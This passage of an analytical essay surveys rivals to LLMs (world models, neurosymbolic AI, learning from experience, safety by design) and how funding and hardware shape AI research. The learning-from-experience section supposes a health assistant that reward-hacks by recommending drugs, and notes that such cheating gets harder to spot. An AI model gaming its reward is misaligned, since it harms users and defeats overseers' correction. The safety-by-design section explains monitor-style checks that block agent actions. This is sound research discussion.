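Small changes in the surroundings can still ruin a world model's performance. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) tested several world models on Push-T, a simulation in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. LeWorldModel succeeded 94 per cent of the time under conditions like those in its training. In a separate robustness test, it succeeded 50.8 per cent of the time with nothing changed and 6 per cent when the background was a different colour. On another task, involving a cube,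 it scored 72 per cent, against 84 per cent for simple imitation. These results do not come from a rival, since LeCun is a co-author of the paper. *AdaJEPA* (2026) reports that letting a model adjust itself while it runs recovers some of the lost performance.

It isn't clear that more training would make these models robust. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) found that as JEPAs trained on Push-T, their predictions kept improving but their planning stopped improving after the first pass through the data. Maes and colleagues also found that prediction error was a poor guide to whether a plan would succeed. LLM developers can expect some gain in ability when the loss falls, but JEPA researchers don't yet have a comparable measure for planning. The planning failures were worse where training data was sparse, so broader data might help more than longer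 training.

The theory of JEPAs has advanced faster than their use in robots. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that under certain conditions a JEPA recovers the hidden variables that describe its world, such as an object's position. Suppose that each variable has a correlation of ρ between one view and the next. A representation that depends linearly on the variable keeps a correlation of ρ, while any part that depends on its square keeps only ρ². If ρ is 0.9 and a fifth of the representation's variance comes from squared terms, the correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882. Training favours the higher correlation, so it removes the squared terms. A plan made with the resulting representation is as good as one made with the true variables, as long as plans are scored only by distances.

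The proof assumes that the hidden variables are independent and Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among the worlds they consider, no other distribution gives this guarantee. Many things that matter to a robot don't fit these assumptions, such as whether a door is open or shut. The researchers show that the result still holds approximately when training falls slightly short of its targets, but this doesn't extend it to worlds that violate the assumptions.

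Balestriero and LeCun (2026) make the most direct comparison with LLMs in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. They measured how similarly a text model and a separately trained image model represent the same items by counting how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours the two models share. A JEPA with 109 million parameters, trained on pairs of texts about the same scene, shared 18.4 per cent of neighbours with the image model. Qwen2.5-72B, an LLM 660 times as large, shared 15.4 per cent. On the same collection of text, the JEPA matched next-word prediction with 42 times fewer training samples.

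This is a striking gain in efficiency, but customers don't pay for performance on this measure. The JEPA turns text into representations but can't generate text. To caption pictures, the researchers connected image encoders to a language model.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, in a deal that valued it at $3.5 billion before the investment. Tech Times reports that in June it had about a dozen staff and no product. In September one of its vice-presidents said it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). Another start-up, Fei-Fei Li's World Labs, has raised about $1.2 billion and generates three-dimensional scenes for games, films and robotics. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes a researcher who left LLMs after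 eight years to found a world-model company, because he thought only applications of LLMs were left to work on.

If the approach succeeds, its main benefit for reliability would be letting a machine predict the result of an action before taking it, which would help with irreversible actions. It would do less to stop a model from inventing a court case, and none of these experiments tested for hallucination.

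### Neurosymbolic AI

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit rules, logic or programs. Gary Marcus has long argued for it, saying that neural networks recognise patterns well but don't follow rules reliably. Programs apply their rules consistently but can't handle cases those rules don't cover.

Suppose a hospital ward has to fill shifts on Monday night, Tuesday morning and Tuesday night. Nobody may work both nights, or a morning straight after a night. A neural network proposes a rota and a program checks it.

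| Proposal | Monday night | Tuesday morning | Tuesday night | Checker's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Ana | Ben | Rejected: Ana works a morning after a night |
| 2 | Ana | Carla | Ana | Rejected: Ana works two nights |
| 3 | Ana | Carla | Ben | Accepted |

The program will never accept a rota that breaks either rule, whatever the network proposes. With three nurses and three shifts there are only 27 possible rotas, so the program could try them all without the network. With 30 nurses and 84 shifts there are about 10¹²⁴, which is too many to try, so a good first guess becomes very useful. But if Carla is on holiday and nobody has entered that into the program, it will still accept the third proposal.

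Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which Trinh and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, combines a language model with a logical engine. The model suggests extra points and lines to add to a geometry diagram, and the engine works out what follows. On 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the engine solved 14 alone, 15 with suggestions from GPT-4 and 25 with suggestions from a small language model trained for the task. This supports Marcus in two ways, because the combination beat either part alone and the small specialist model's suggestions led to more solutions than those of GPT-4, the largest general model of its day. But in July 2025, experimental general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary language and no logical engine.

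The big companies now use both methods. Their agents write programs, run them and read the results. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had to produce work that passed a proof checker. Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* summarises Marcus's view that the companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods, for instance in Claude Code, while telling the public that scaling alone will work.

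Marcus is right that such systems are neurosymbolic in a plain sense. If a model writes a short program to count overdue invoices, the program gives the same total every time, which the model might not do on its own. This is evidence against the claim that larger networks would make such tools unnecessary.

Pairing LLMs with tools such as Python and proof checkers doesn't count much against the spending on scaling. These tools existed long before LLMs and are cheap to run. The new part is a model that can write the program or the proof, which companies got by scaling. The tools are also general, whereas older symbolic systems contained facts and rules that experts had written for one subject. Sutton's 2019 essay warned against building in human knowledge, and a general proof checker contains very little of it.

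In the interview, Marcus says that general intelligence needs much more than tools. It also needs better world models, better reasoning about time and space, and a way to form structured representations from raw data, which he says will take at least ten years. By his account, then, no finished alternative exists yet. The alternatives open to investors today are mostly hybrids that include an LLM. Harmonic, for example, which had raised about $295 million by the end of 2025, uses a language model to write proofs that a program checks.

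### Learning from experience

In a podcast interview in September 2025, Sutton argued that an LLM learns what a person would say, whereas an intelligent system should predict what will happen and learn from its errors. LLMs also largely stop learning when training ends, so a customer can correct the same mistake repeatedly without changing the model's parameters. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that imitating people could give a system the starting point it needs to learn from experience.

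In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton propose agents that learn continuously over months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation. The agents would act in the world through more than text, and their rewards would come from measured results, not from a person's opinion of their answers. A health assistant, for example, could learn from its user's heart rate, sleep and activity.

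The method has produced excellent results in games. AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and colleagues described in 2017, started with only the rules of Go and played 4.9 million games against itself over three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The method has also worked in mathematics. According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by practising with a proof checker. In 2024, AlphaProof and a version of AlphaGeometry together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

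In Go and formal proof, a computer can check every attempt quickly, exactly and with little computation. A health assistant might wait months to learn whether its advice worked, and it can't try 100 million treatments on its users. Learning from experience in fields like health therefore requires either a good simulator or a far more efficient way to learn, which is why supporters of this approach also care about world models.

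LLM developers have already adopted part of this programme, because reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is a form of learning from experience. Silver and Sutton would say that this learning still happens mainly before release and starts from human text. The question for Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is whether a system would do better without starting from human text. Press reports in early 2026 put the company's first funding round at about $1 billion.

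Even if the approach solved the generalisation problem, it could make alignment harder by giving agents new measures to cheat. A health assistant rewarded for lowering a user's resting heart rate might recommend certain drugs because they work faster than exercise. Silver and Sutton suggest that people's feedback could gradually correct a badly chosen reward, and that the slowness of real-world experience would limit how fast things go wrong. But correcting the reward depends on people noticing the problem, which becomes harder as agents get better at reward hacking.

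### Safety by design

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the danger comes from giving very capable systems goals of their own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate possible explanations of the evidence, and another would answer questions by weighing those explanations by probability. Developers could use it to check the actions of an ordinary agent.

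Suppose an agent wants to delete a large file to free up space. The Scientist AI considers two explanations of the file:

| Explanation | Probability | Chance that deletion does harm |
|---|---|---|
| It is a temporary copy | 90% | 0.1% |
| Another team is using it | 10% | 80% |

The overall chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.8, or about 8 per cent. If the limit is 1 per cent, the system blocks the deletion. An agent that considered only the most likely explanation would have estimated the risk at 0.1 per cent and gone ahead.

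In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and colleagues studied a cautious rule that judges risk by the most dangerous explanation that is still plausible. They proved limits on the true risk under this kind of rule and tested it in simple simulated games. Some alarming explanation is nearly always available, however, so a very cautious system would block much of an agent's useful work. The rule also needs trustworthy probabilities, and training a large network to produce them for messy, real situations is an open problem.

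Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build such a system, with about $30 million from donors. The proposal addresses both main complaints about LLMs, since a system that reports its own uncertainty shouldn't guess confidently and one without goals has no reason to cheat. But most of the published argument for it is theoretical.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes safety assurances that are closer to proof. The approach has three components: a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the AI's actions against that statement. For a power grid, the statement might be that no line ever carries more than its rated load. ARIA, a British government research agency, put £59 million into this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme.

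Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a formal proof applies only to a model of the system, and that nobody has a sufficiently accurate model of a city or a human body. His objection seems right for the most ambitious uses. It matters less for a power grid or a piece of software, where engineers already have good models and have mostly avoided proofs because they take so much work. Verifying the 8,700 lines of code in seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years.

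LLMs have become very good at writing such proofs, which is greatly reducing the work they take. Scaling may therefore benefit the programme that offers the strongest guarantees more than any other, even though that programme is meant to replace scaling.

### What the rivals have to spend

The table adds up the funding of the main organisations. Some of the figures are approximate.

| Organisation | Programme | Funding |
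|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | World models | $1.03bn |
| World Labs | World models | about $1.2bn |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Learning from experience | about $1bn |
| Harmonic | Neurosymbolic AI | about $0.3bn |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | Safety by design | about $0.08bn |
| LawZero | Safety by design | about $0.03bn |
| Total | | about $3.6bn |

The nine cloud companies TrendForce tracks expect to spend $957 billion in 2026. The total above is 0.4 per cent of that, or what those companies would spend in about 33 hours, and it has to fund the six organisations for several years.

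This comparison exaggerates the neglect somewhat. It leaves out research inside large companies, which produced both V-JEPA 2 and AlphaProof. It also compares research budgets with spending on data centres that serve paying customers, among other uses. A fairer comparison is with the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and training compute in 2024, when the industry was much smaller. The six organisations together have raised less than that.

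The money is also unevenly divided. The two safety programmes together have 3 per cent of the total, even though they address the alignment problem most directly.

### Are LLMs the only approach that works?

In July 2026 *The Atlantic* published "Generative AI Is an Engineering Disaster". Defenders replied that LLMs, whatever their faults, are the only approach anyone has found that works.

AlphaFold, which is not an LLM, predicts the structures of proteins, and its developers shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2024, so LLMs are not the only useful kind of AI. The case for LLMs is much stronger for general-purpose systems. No world model or Scientist AI can write software, summarise a contract and plan a trip, and customers pay for Claude because it can do many such things. An investor who wants a share of that market in 2026 has no other technology to invest in.

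The alternative approaches may have produced so few results because they are wrong, or because nobody has tried them on a large enough scale.

A lack of money can't be the whole explanation, because earlier breakthroughs showed clear results on tiny budgets. In 2012 the image-recognition network AlexNet won its field's main competition by a wide margin after about a week of training on two gaming chips. In 2018 OpenAI trained the first GPT model on eight chips for a month, and it beat the best existing systems on nine of 12 language tests. AMI Labs could afford thousands of such experiments, so if JEPAs had a similar advantage in ordinary language work, the company could probably demonstrate it.

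However, good ideas can look weak for a long time. LeCun built his convolutional neural network, the design behind AlexNet, in the late 1980s. It read handwritten digits well, but more than 20 years passed before chips and data were good enough for it to dominate computer vision. An investor in 2005 who judged it by its results would have passed over an idea that later became very valuable.

World models have a small-scale advantage like AlexNet's in robot control and in matching text to images, but not in the work that LLMs do. They also seem to improve with size. Increasing *V-JEPA 2* from 300 million to a billion parameters raised its score for predicting people's next actions in a kitchen from 32.7 to 38.0. Balestriero and LeCun found a scaling law that predicted how well 85 new models would match an image model, about as accurately as training each one a second time would have. The field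 has no similar law for planning. Maes and colleagues think that robustness may require both new designs and systematic scaling, so "untried at scale" is a fair but probably incomplete description of world models.

LLM developers have successfully used large parts of both neurosymbolic AI and learning from experience at enormous scale. The 2026 proofs, for example, needed a language model, reinforcement learning and a proof checker, so the systems now cited as evidence that LLMs work include much of what the critics had recommended. The purer versions, such as an agent that starts without human text, remain untested outside games and other simulated worlds.

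Safety by design is the least tested of the four alternatives. The objection that only LLMs work is weakest here, because almost nobody has funded research to find out whether safety by design works.

### Would a rival need the same chips?

Most alternatives would run on the same hardware as LLMs. JEPAs are neural networks, and researchers train them on Nvidia chips with the same basic method as LLMs. Agents that learn from experience need compute for millions of attempts, and a Scientist AI would need large networks to weigh its explanations. Proof checkers run well on ordinary processors, but the models that write the proofs don't.

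The alternatives have so far used little computing power. Training the largest V-JEPA 2 model directly on long, high-resolution video clips would have taken one A100 chip about 60 years. The researchers cut this to about seven years by using short, low-resolution clips for most of the training. The same chip, running at 40 per cent of its top speed, would need about 150 years to train Chinchilla, an LLM that developers surpassed long ago.

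Running a world model could take much more computing power. V-JEPA 2 needed 16 seconds on a gaming chip to choose each movement of up to about 13 centimetres. A robot using that planner would need 16 times the computing speed to make one movement a second. Fu and colleagues' planner is 32 times as fast as the earlier JEPA planners they compared it with, so better methods may reduce the computing power needed before many robots are on sale.

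A successful rival to LLMs would hurt some investors much more than others. The owner of a data centre could rent its chips to a robotics company, though probably for less if the new method needed far less computing. An LLM developer would lose more, because its trained models and much of its expertise would be worth less, and it would still owe its minimum payments for computing capacity. It would lose the most if the rival could do the same office work. World models are mostly meant for physical work, which LLMs hardly do today, so a breakthrough there could add to the demand for chips without taking many of Anthropic's or OpenAI's customers.

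## How does the flow of capital shape AI research?

Alternatives to LLMs may have produced few results partly because they have had little funding. Funding can give one approach an advantage over another in several ways, some of which would persist even if every investor were well informed.

### Chips and software that suit one kind of model

A neural network spends most of its computing time multiplying large tables of numbers. Each multiplication breaks down into many small sums that don't depend on each other, so a chip that does thousands of them at once finishes much sooner than one that does them one at a time. Graphics processors (GPUs) were designed to work this way for video games. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that neural networks owe much of their success to this accident. Researchers had most of the algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors couldn't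 train networks with many layers. In 2012, a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

Hooker uses "hardware lottery" to mean that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Symbolic AI, the ancestor of today's neurosymbolic systems, benefited from an earlier lottery. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned LISP and Prolog, programming languages that were good for logic but awkward for neural networks. Engineers also designed several of the special AI computers of the 1980s for logic.

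Today's chips favor neural networks, and certain kinds in particular. Hooker's main example of a design at a disadvantage is the capsule network, which was meant to recognize rotated objects in images more reliably. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built to multiply tables of numbers. If a new method needs half as many operations as an established one, but the available chips perform them at a twentieth of the speed, it will take ten times as long, and most researchers will drop it. A chip designed for the new method might reverse the result, but in 2020 Hooker estimated that a new chip would cost $30–80 million and take two to three years to develop. No manufacturer would spend that on a method without customers.

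*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips tuned for transformers, the network design behind nearly all LLMs, could lead researchers to neglect other designs such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token. It also notes that concentrating on whatever runs well today can speed up progress, as it did for deep learning. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for new kinds of hardware before that hardware is widely available, which would give manufacturers a market to build for.

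The hardware lottery isn't much of an obstacle for the rivals to LLMs that investors have funded so far, because most of them, including JEPAs, run on the same chips as LLMs. It is a bigger obstacle for more distant ideas, such as computing with light or with chips that imitate neurons.

### Who has the compute and the people

Universities used to build many of the largest models. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined 650 notable models and selected those whose training compute was in the top quarter for their time. Academic laboratories produced about 65 per cent of these in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. In 2022, teams consisting only of company researchers produced 81 per cent of them. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released that year, companies built 16 on their own and universities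 built one.

Many university researchers now study models that companies give away. Google released a language model called BERT in 2018, and the number of papers about it and related models at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Studying free models is a cheap way to do useful research, but it lets companies influence what universities study by choosing which models to release.

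Researchers, like compute, have moved to industry. In 2004, 21 per cent of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry, and by 2020 almost 70 per cent did. Marcus writes that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has apparently hired some experts at $100 million a year. Few people can be earning that much, but one such salary is more than three times what the safety non-profit LawZero started with. High pay draws researchers to whatever the richest companies want done, which at present is mostly LLMs, though a company could pay as much for work on world models.

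### Benchmarks and secrecy

Researchers usually judge a new method by tests designed with the old one in mind. A JEPA can't write text, so it has no score on a programming benchmark and won't appear in the rankings that customers and investors read. Even when a test suits both methods, the established one has had years of tuning. Suppose a new design would eventually score ten points more than the old one, but scores five points less before tuning. A reviewer who looks only at the scores will reject it, and nobody will tune it. Companies also have the most resources for competing on benchmarks. Across 20 benchmarks, a company working alone or with a university had the leading model 62 per cent of the time before 2017 and 91 per cent of the time from 2020.

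Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to learn from what companies have tried. Besiroglu and colleagues list several reasons for a company to publish, including attracting staff, impressing investors and stopping competitors from patenting an idea, but none of these is a reason to publish a failure. If a large laboratory has found that a rival design doesn't work and hasn't published the result, a university may spend a grant finding out the same thing. If the design worked but didn't fit the company's products, outsiders may never hear about it.

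Companies can also discourage criticism of their own approach. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) says that Google opposed a paper on the risks of large language models, and that the dispute ended with the company dismissing two of its leading ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Google said that Gebru had resigned.

### What investors know how to fund

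Marcus cites the entrepreneur Phil Libin's view that investors understand scaling better than they understand new ideas. A company that wants $10 billion for data centres can show how sales grew after the last expansion, while a researcher who wants $10 million to test an idea has no such figures.

Marcus also blames the way venture capitalists earn their money. They invest on behalf of clients such as pension funds and typically charge 2 per cent of the fund each year, whether or not the investments succeed. On a $1 billion fund that lasts ten years, they collect $200 million in fees. They usually take a fifth of the profits too, but they would have to double their clients' money to earn another $200 million that way. A technology that can absorb very large sums therefore appeals to them even if it may fail.

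This incentive is real, but it can't explain much of the trillion dollars. The fee is the same whether the fund backs an LLM developer or a world-model company, so it encourages big investments of any kind. A fund manager who loses clients' money will also struggle to raise another fund. More importantly, most of the spending on data centres comes from the cloud companies' own cash, bonds and shares, and nobody collects a 2 per cent fee on that money. Managers at the cloud companies have a simpler reason to prefer LLMs, since they already have the hardware, staff and customers for them.

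### How an inferior technology can win

These channels can reinforce each other. LLM sales pay for chips and staff, which improve the models and increase sales. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, shows how such a loop can leave everyone with the worse of two technologies, even though each person chooses sensibly.

Suppose technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 0.1 with every adoption, while B is worth 8 at first but gains 0.3.

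| Earlier adoptions | Value of A if everyone chose A | Value of B if everyone chose B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 50 | 15 | 23 |

The first user chooses A because 10 is more than 8. Each adoption makes A slightly better, so every later user chooses it too. After 50 adoptions, A is worth 15, but B would have been worth 23 if users had adopted it instead. The result is lock-in, because the next user has to choose between A at 15 and an undeveloped B at 8.

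Arthur's full model adds luck. Half of the users naturally prefer A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose each preference is worth 3 points and each adoption adds 0.5 points to the technology chosen. Once either technology is seven adoptions ahead, its lead is worth 3.5 points, which outweighs any user's preference for the other, and everyone chooses it from then on. Each technology starts with an equal chance of winning, and one locks in after 49 adoptions on average. If A gets three adoptions ahead by luck, its chance of winning rises to 71 per cent.

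In an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur argues that the timing of subsidies is crucial, because small ones do nothing after lock-in and large ones may drive out the other technology. In the first example, a government that wanted to establish B at the start would have to compensate the first seven users, at a total cost of about 8. If it waited until A had 50 adoptions, it would have to compensate 24 users, at a cost of about 85.

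Nuclear power is a well-known possible case, which the economist Robin Cowan described in 1990. The US Navy chose reactors cooled by ordinary water for its submarines, partly because they were compact, and that early investment gave the design a head start in power stations. Klinger and colleagues describe the design as less suitable for civilian use. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* also attributes the choice largely to factors outside the technology, and says gas-cooled reactors had once seemed likely to dominate.

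It is harder to show that gas-cooled reactors would have been better. Britain kept building them, and one of its second-generation plants, Dungeness B, took 18 years from the start of construction to produce any electricity. The design may have been worse, or it may have suffered because most of the world's experience was with the other kind. Most claims of lock-in are hard to test because the losing technology never gets the same chance to improve.

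Two of Arthur's assumptions fit AI badly. In the model, nobody owns either technology, so nobody has a reason to pay for B's early losses. But venture capitalists can own part of AMI Labs and profit if world models succeed. The model also assumes that technologies keep improving as more people adopt them. Arthur notes that if the improvements run out, both technologies can survive. If scaling is running out of gains, as some critics say, LLMs' advantage over their rivals should therefore become less secure.

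### Why markets neglect some ideas and crowd into others

Even without lock-in, investors may get too little of the benefit from an idea that pays off only later. Acemoglu (2010), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, argues that a market favours research with immediate profits because somebody else is likely to improve on an invention before there is a market for it. Kortum (2012), in *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"*, illustrates this by asking why electric cars weren't better. An inventor who improved them before they had a mass market would have earned little.

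Suppose an invention will be worth using in ten years, and each year there is a 20 per cent chance that a better version replaces it. The inventor has only an 11 per cent chance (0.8^10) of still owning the best version by then. Later versions build on the first, so society keeps most of the benefit even when the inventor's investors don't. Acemoglu thinks differences in researchers' interests and beliefs partly remedy this, because some researchers will work on an idea even if it is unprofitable. Those differences help less if the largest companies hire most of these researchers and choose their projects.

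Electric cars did eventually reach a mass market, with a lot of help from public subsidies. So a neglected technology can recover, but it may take decades and government money.

*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) explains why too many researchers may crowd into a popular field even when its profits are immediate. Suppose two researchers can each choose between two problems, a popular one worth 160 if solved and another worth 100. A researcher working alone has a 50 per cent chance of solving either problem, and two working on the same problem have a 75 per cent chance together.

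| | Both on the popular problem | One on each |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total value | 120 | 130 |
| Expected value to each researcher | 60 | 80 and 50 |

Society does better if the researchers split up between the two problems. But the researcher on the less popular problem can raise their own expected reward from 50 to 60 by switching, because part of that gain comes at the other researcher's expense. With these chances of success, both will work on the popular problem when society would be better off if they split up, as long as the popular problem is worth between 1.33 and 2 times as much as the other. If it is worth more than twice as much, working on it together is also best for society. So even an extreme concentration on LLMs could be efficient if LLMs are far more valuable than anything else researchers could work on.

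Hopenhayn and Squintani find larger losses when researchers can move between problems. Each success forces everyone else in that field to find another problem and pay the cost of moving. Patents don't help, because they reward whoever solves a problem, and nobody owns a problem before it is solved. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidies for less profitable fields instead. *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) also finds that companies race towards easy but less valuable projects, and that patents and prizes may fail to correct this. A good policy would have to account for the inventions that companies could have pursued but didn't, and governments are badly placed to know what those are.

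### In what order should someone try the options?

A useful benchmark is what a single investor would do who paid all the costs and received all the benefits. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved this problem for options whose value is unknown until someone pays to find out. Each option has a reserve value, z. An investor who already had something worth z wouldn't care whether they paid to investigate the option or stopped. For an option that costs c to investigate and has a probability p of being worth X (and is otherwise worth nothing), z satisfies

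c = p × (X − z)

Weitzman's rule is to try the option with the highest reserve value first, and to stop when the best result so far is worth more than the reserve value of any remaining option. An option's reserve value is how much the best result so far would have to be worth for the expected improvement from trying the option to equal its cost. An established method that costs 10 and is certain to be worth 60 has a reserve value of 50. A long shot that also costs 10, with a 20 per cent chance of being worth 200, has a reserve value of 150, because 0.2 × (200 − 150) = 10. The long shot should therefore go first, although its average return is lower.

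| Plan | Average return after costs |
|---|---|
| Long shot only | 30 |
| Established method only | 50 |
| Established method, then long shot | 68 |
| Long shot, then established method if it fails | 70 |

Trying the long shot first adds only 2, because it saves the cost of the established method only in the one case in five where the long shot works. Most of the benefit comes from trying both methods. The long shot should go first if its chance of success is above one in 15. Much of the argument about AI research is about how large that chance is, which the rule can't determine.

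Which option to try first also depends on how long each takes. The lecture slides *Optimal Search and One-Sided Search* (2015) give a version of the formula that accounts for this. If the established method gives its result at once, an investor who wants 5 per cent a year should try the long shot first only if it takes less than about six years. For an investor who wants 10 per cent, the limit is about three years. Marcus expects some of the research he favours to take at least ten years. However, this version of the formula assumes that the investor tests one option at a time, whereas the AI industry can easily afford to test several at once.

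The rule's other assumptions fit AI badly too:

- Weitzman treats the options as independent. In AI, progress on one method often changes the value of another, as when LLMs make it cheaper to write safety proofs.
- Only the best result counts in the model, but some of the best AI systems combine several methods.
- Doval points out that Weitzman's searcher can't take an option without investigating it first. Businesses are already using LLMs while they find out how far they can trust them.

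The most serious problem with the rule is that it ignores learning by doing. Suppose each further 10 spent on the established method adds 20 to its value. After five rounds it is worth 160, which is more than the long shot's reserve value, so under the rule the search stops. But if the long shot had worked and then improved at the same rate, five rounds would have taken it from 200 to 300. The rule compares what the options are worth when someone first investigates them. It should compare what they could become, which nobody can discover for a fee of 10. This is a good reason to start work on alternatives early, but it also gives supporters of a bad idea an excuse to keep asking for more time.

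### Has AI research become narrower?

Klinger and colleagues tried to measure this using 1.84 million scientific papers posted online up to August 2020. They picked out the papers about AI, used a program to sort the words in their abstracts into topics, and calculated how evenly the research was spread across topics and how different the topics were from each other. One of their measures adds up the squares of the topics' shares, and a higher score means less diversity. The score is 0.25 if four topics have equal shares, and 0.52 if one has 70 per cent and the other three have 10 per cent each.

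On most measures, the diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising around 2017. This suggests that the field had stagnated more than it had narrowed, and it was still more diverse than before the deep learning boom. However, the overall growth of AI research could hide a decline in particular topics. Symbolic methods lost share, while computer vision and language gained.

Klinger and colleagues compared random samples of 1,000 papers and found that research involving companies was less diverse than other research on every measure. Companies concentrated on areas such as advertising, recommendations and hardware for deep learning, while universities did more work on health, law and ethics. The comparison between individual organisations is less convincing, because only five of the 18 estimates show a statistically significant difference between companies and other institutions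 after adjusting for the number of papers. In all five, companies were narrower. Some of the narrowest institutions were universities, including MIT and Stanford, so private ownership can't be the only cause of narrow research.

Resources may shape AI research as much as ownership does. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology firms and the top 50 universities had participated more in major AI conferences since 2012. They attribute the growing gap between large firms and less prestigious universities to unequal access to computing power.

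The evidence for industry's dominance is much stronger than the evidence that research topics have narrowed. Industry's share of the ten largest models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. Stanford University's AI Index, which counts notable models of any size, put industry's share at nearly 90 per cent in 2024, up from 60 per cent in 2023. Industry's share of research papers is far lower. In 2020, 38 per cent of papers at leading AI conferences had an author from industry, compared with 22 per cent in 2000. University researchers still publish many ideas, but they can rarely test them at the largest scale.

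Klinger and colleagues' data end more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so they can't show how spending on LLMs has since affected the choice of topics. Public papers are also a poor guide to what companies study in secret.

### Does the boom also pay for its rivals?

Some of the money for LLMs has clearly helped other approaches. The main rival organisations raised most of their money during the boom, and investors probably wouldn't have put $1 billion into a new world-model company if LLMs hadn't made AI so valuable. Meta and Google used profits from other businesses to pay for V-JEPA 2 and AlphaFold. Companies also give away software such as PyTorch, which researchers use to build many kinds of neural network, and are building data centres that could run a rival's models too.

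This is good evidence against the strongest version of lock-in, in which alternatives can't get started at all. So is the history of symbolic AI, which once had the programming languages, the specialized computers and most of the researchers, yet lost its place to neural networks. But neural networks relied on chips whose development the games industry had funded, and they succeeded after a few researchers had persisted for decades with little commercial support.

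The AI boom has made computing more expensive for researchers with fixed budgets. After CoreWeave's recent price rises, the same grant would rent between 23 and 33 per cent fewer hours on one of its older Nvidia chips. A start-up with $1 billion can absorb that, but a university group may have to drop half of its experiments to finish the rest. If investors turn against AI, the boom might still help research by leaving behind cheap second-hand chips.

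The boom therefore seems to favour alternatives that look like good businesses and can attract a famous founder. It helps much less with earlier-stage ideas, or those whose benefits nobody can sell. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* adds that if a few companies control the leading models, competition in research itself may weaken.

### Public compute and research grants

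Governments could pay for some of the research that the market leaves out, but they start from a very low base. In 2021 US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI, while companies around the world spent more than $340 billion. Canada's public research computers have met only about a fifth of academic demand for GPUs. In 2023 a US task force proposed a National AI Research Resource that would cost $2.6 billion over six years. That is about $430 million a year, or less than 0.05% of what the nine largest cloud companies will invest in 2026.

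On such budgets, public computers can't match the leading companies' training runs, but they can test whether many new ideas work at a moderate scale. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. At 40 per cent of their top speed, they could repeat Chinchilla's training in about three days. The main training of the largest V-JEPA 2 model would take them less than half a day if the work divided perfectly. Results from a machine of this size could persuade investors to pay for the next step, but they can't show whether an idea would keep improving at a thousand times that scale.

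More compute won't correct the other distortions. Public machines mostly use the same chips as private ones, so they don't help researchers whose methods need different hardware. Hooker wants sustained public and private funding for such hardware, and notes that chips based on new materials can take 10 to 20 years to develop. Universities would also need money for salaries and for engineers who can run large clusters. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that academic groups often lack these engineers, and a researcher who has to repair failed training runs has less time for research.

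How governments allocate the compute matters at least as much as the amount. If a committee gives it to the applicants with the best benchmark scores, most will go to small improvements in LLMs, which companies already have good reasons to fund. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend reserving it for work that industry is likely to neglect, such as examining large models independently, making them safer, building tools for neglected diseases, and testing risky new approaches. Most of the risky approaches will fail, and a government that expects otherwise may cancel the programme too soon. But Arthur's example suggests that supporting an alternative is much cheaper before the established technology gets far ahead, and early experiments can be small. For the cost of one $30 million chip design, a government could give 100 research groups $300,000 each.

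## How much should go to safety and reliability research?

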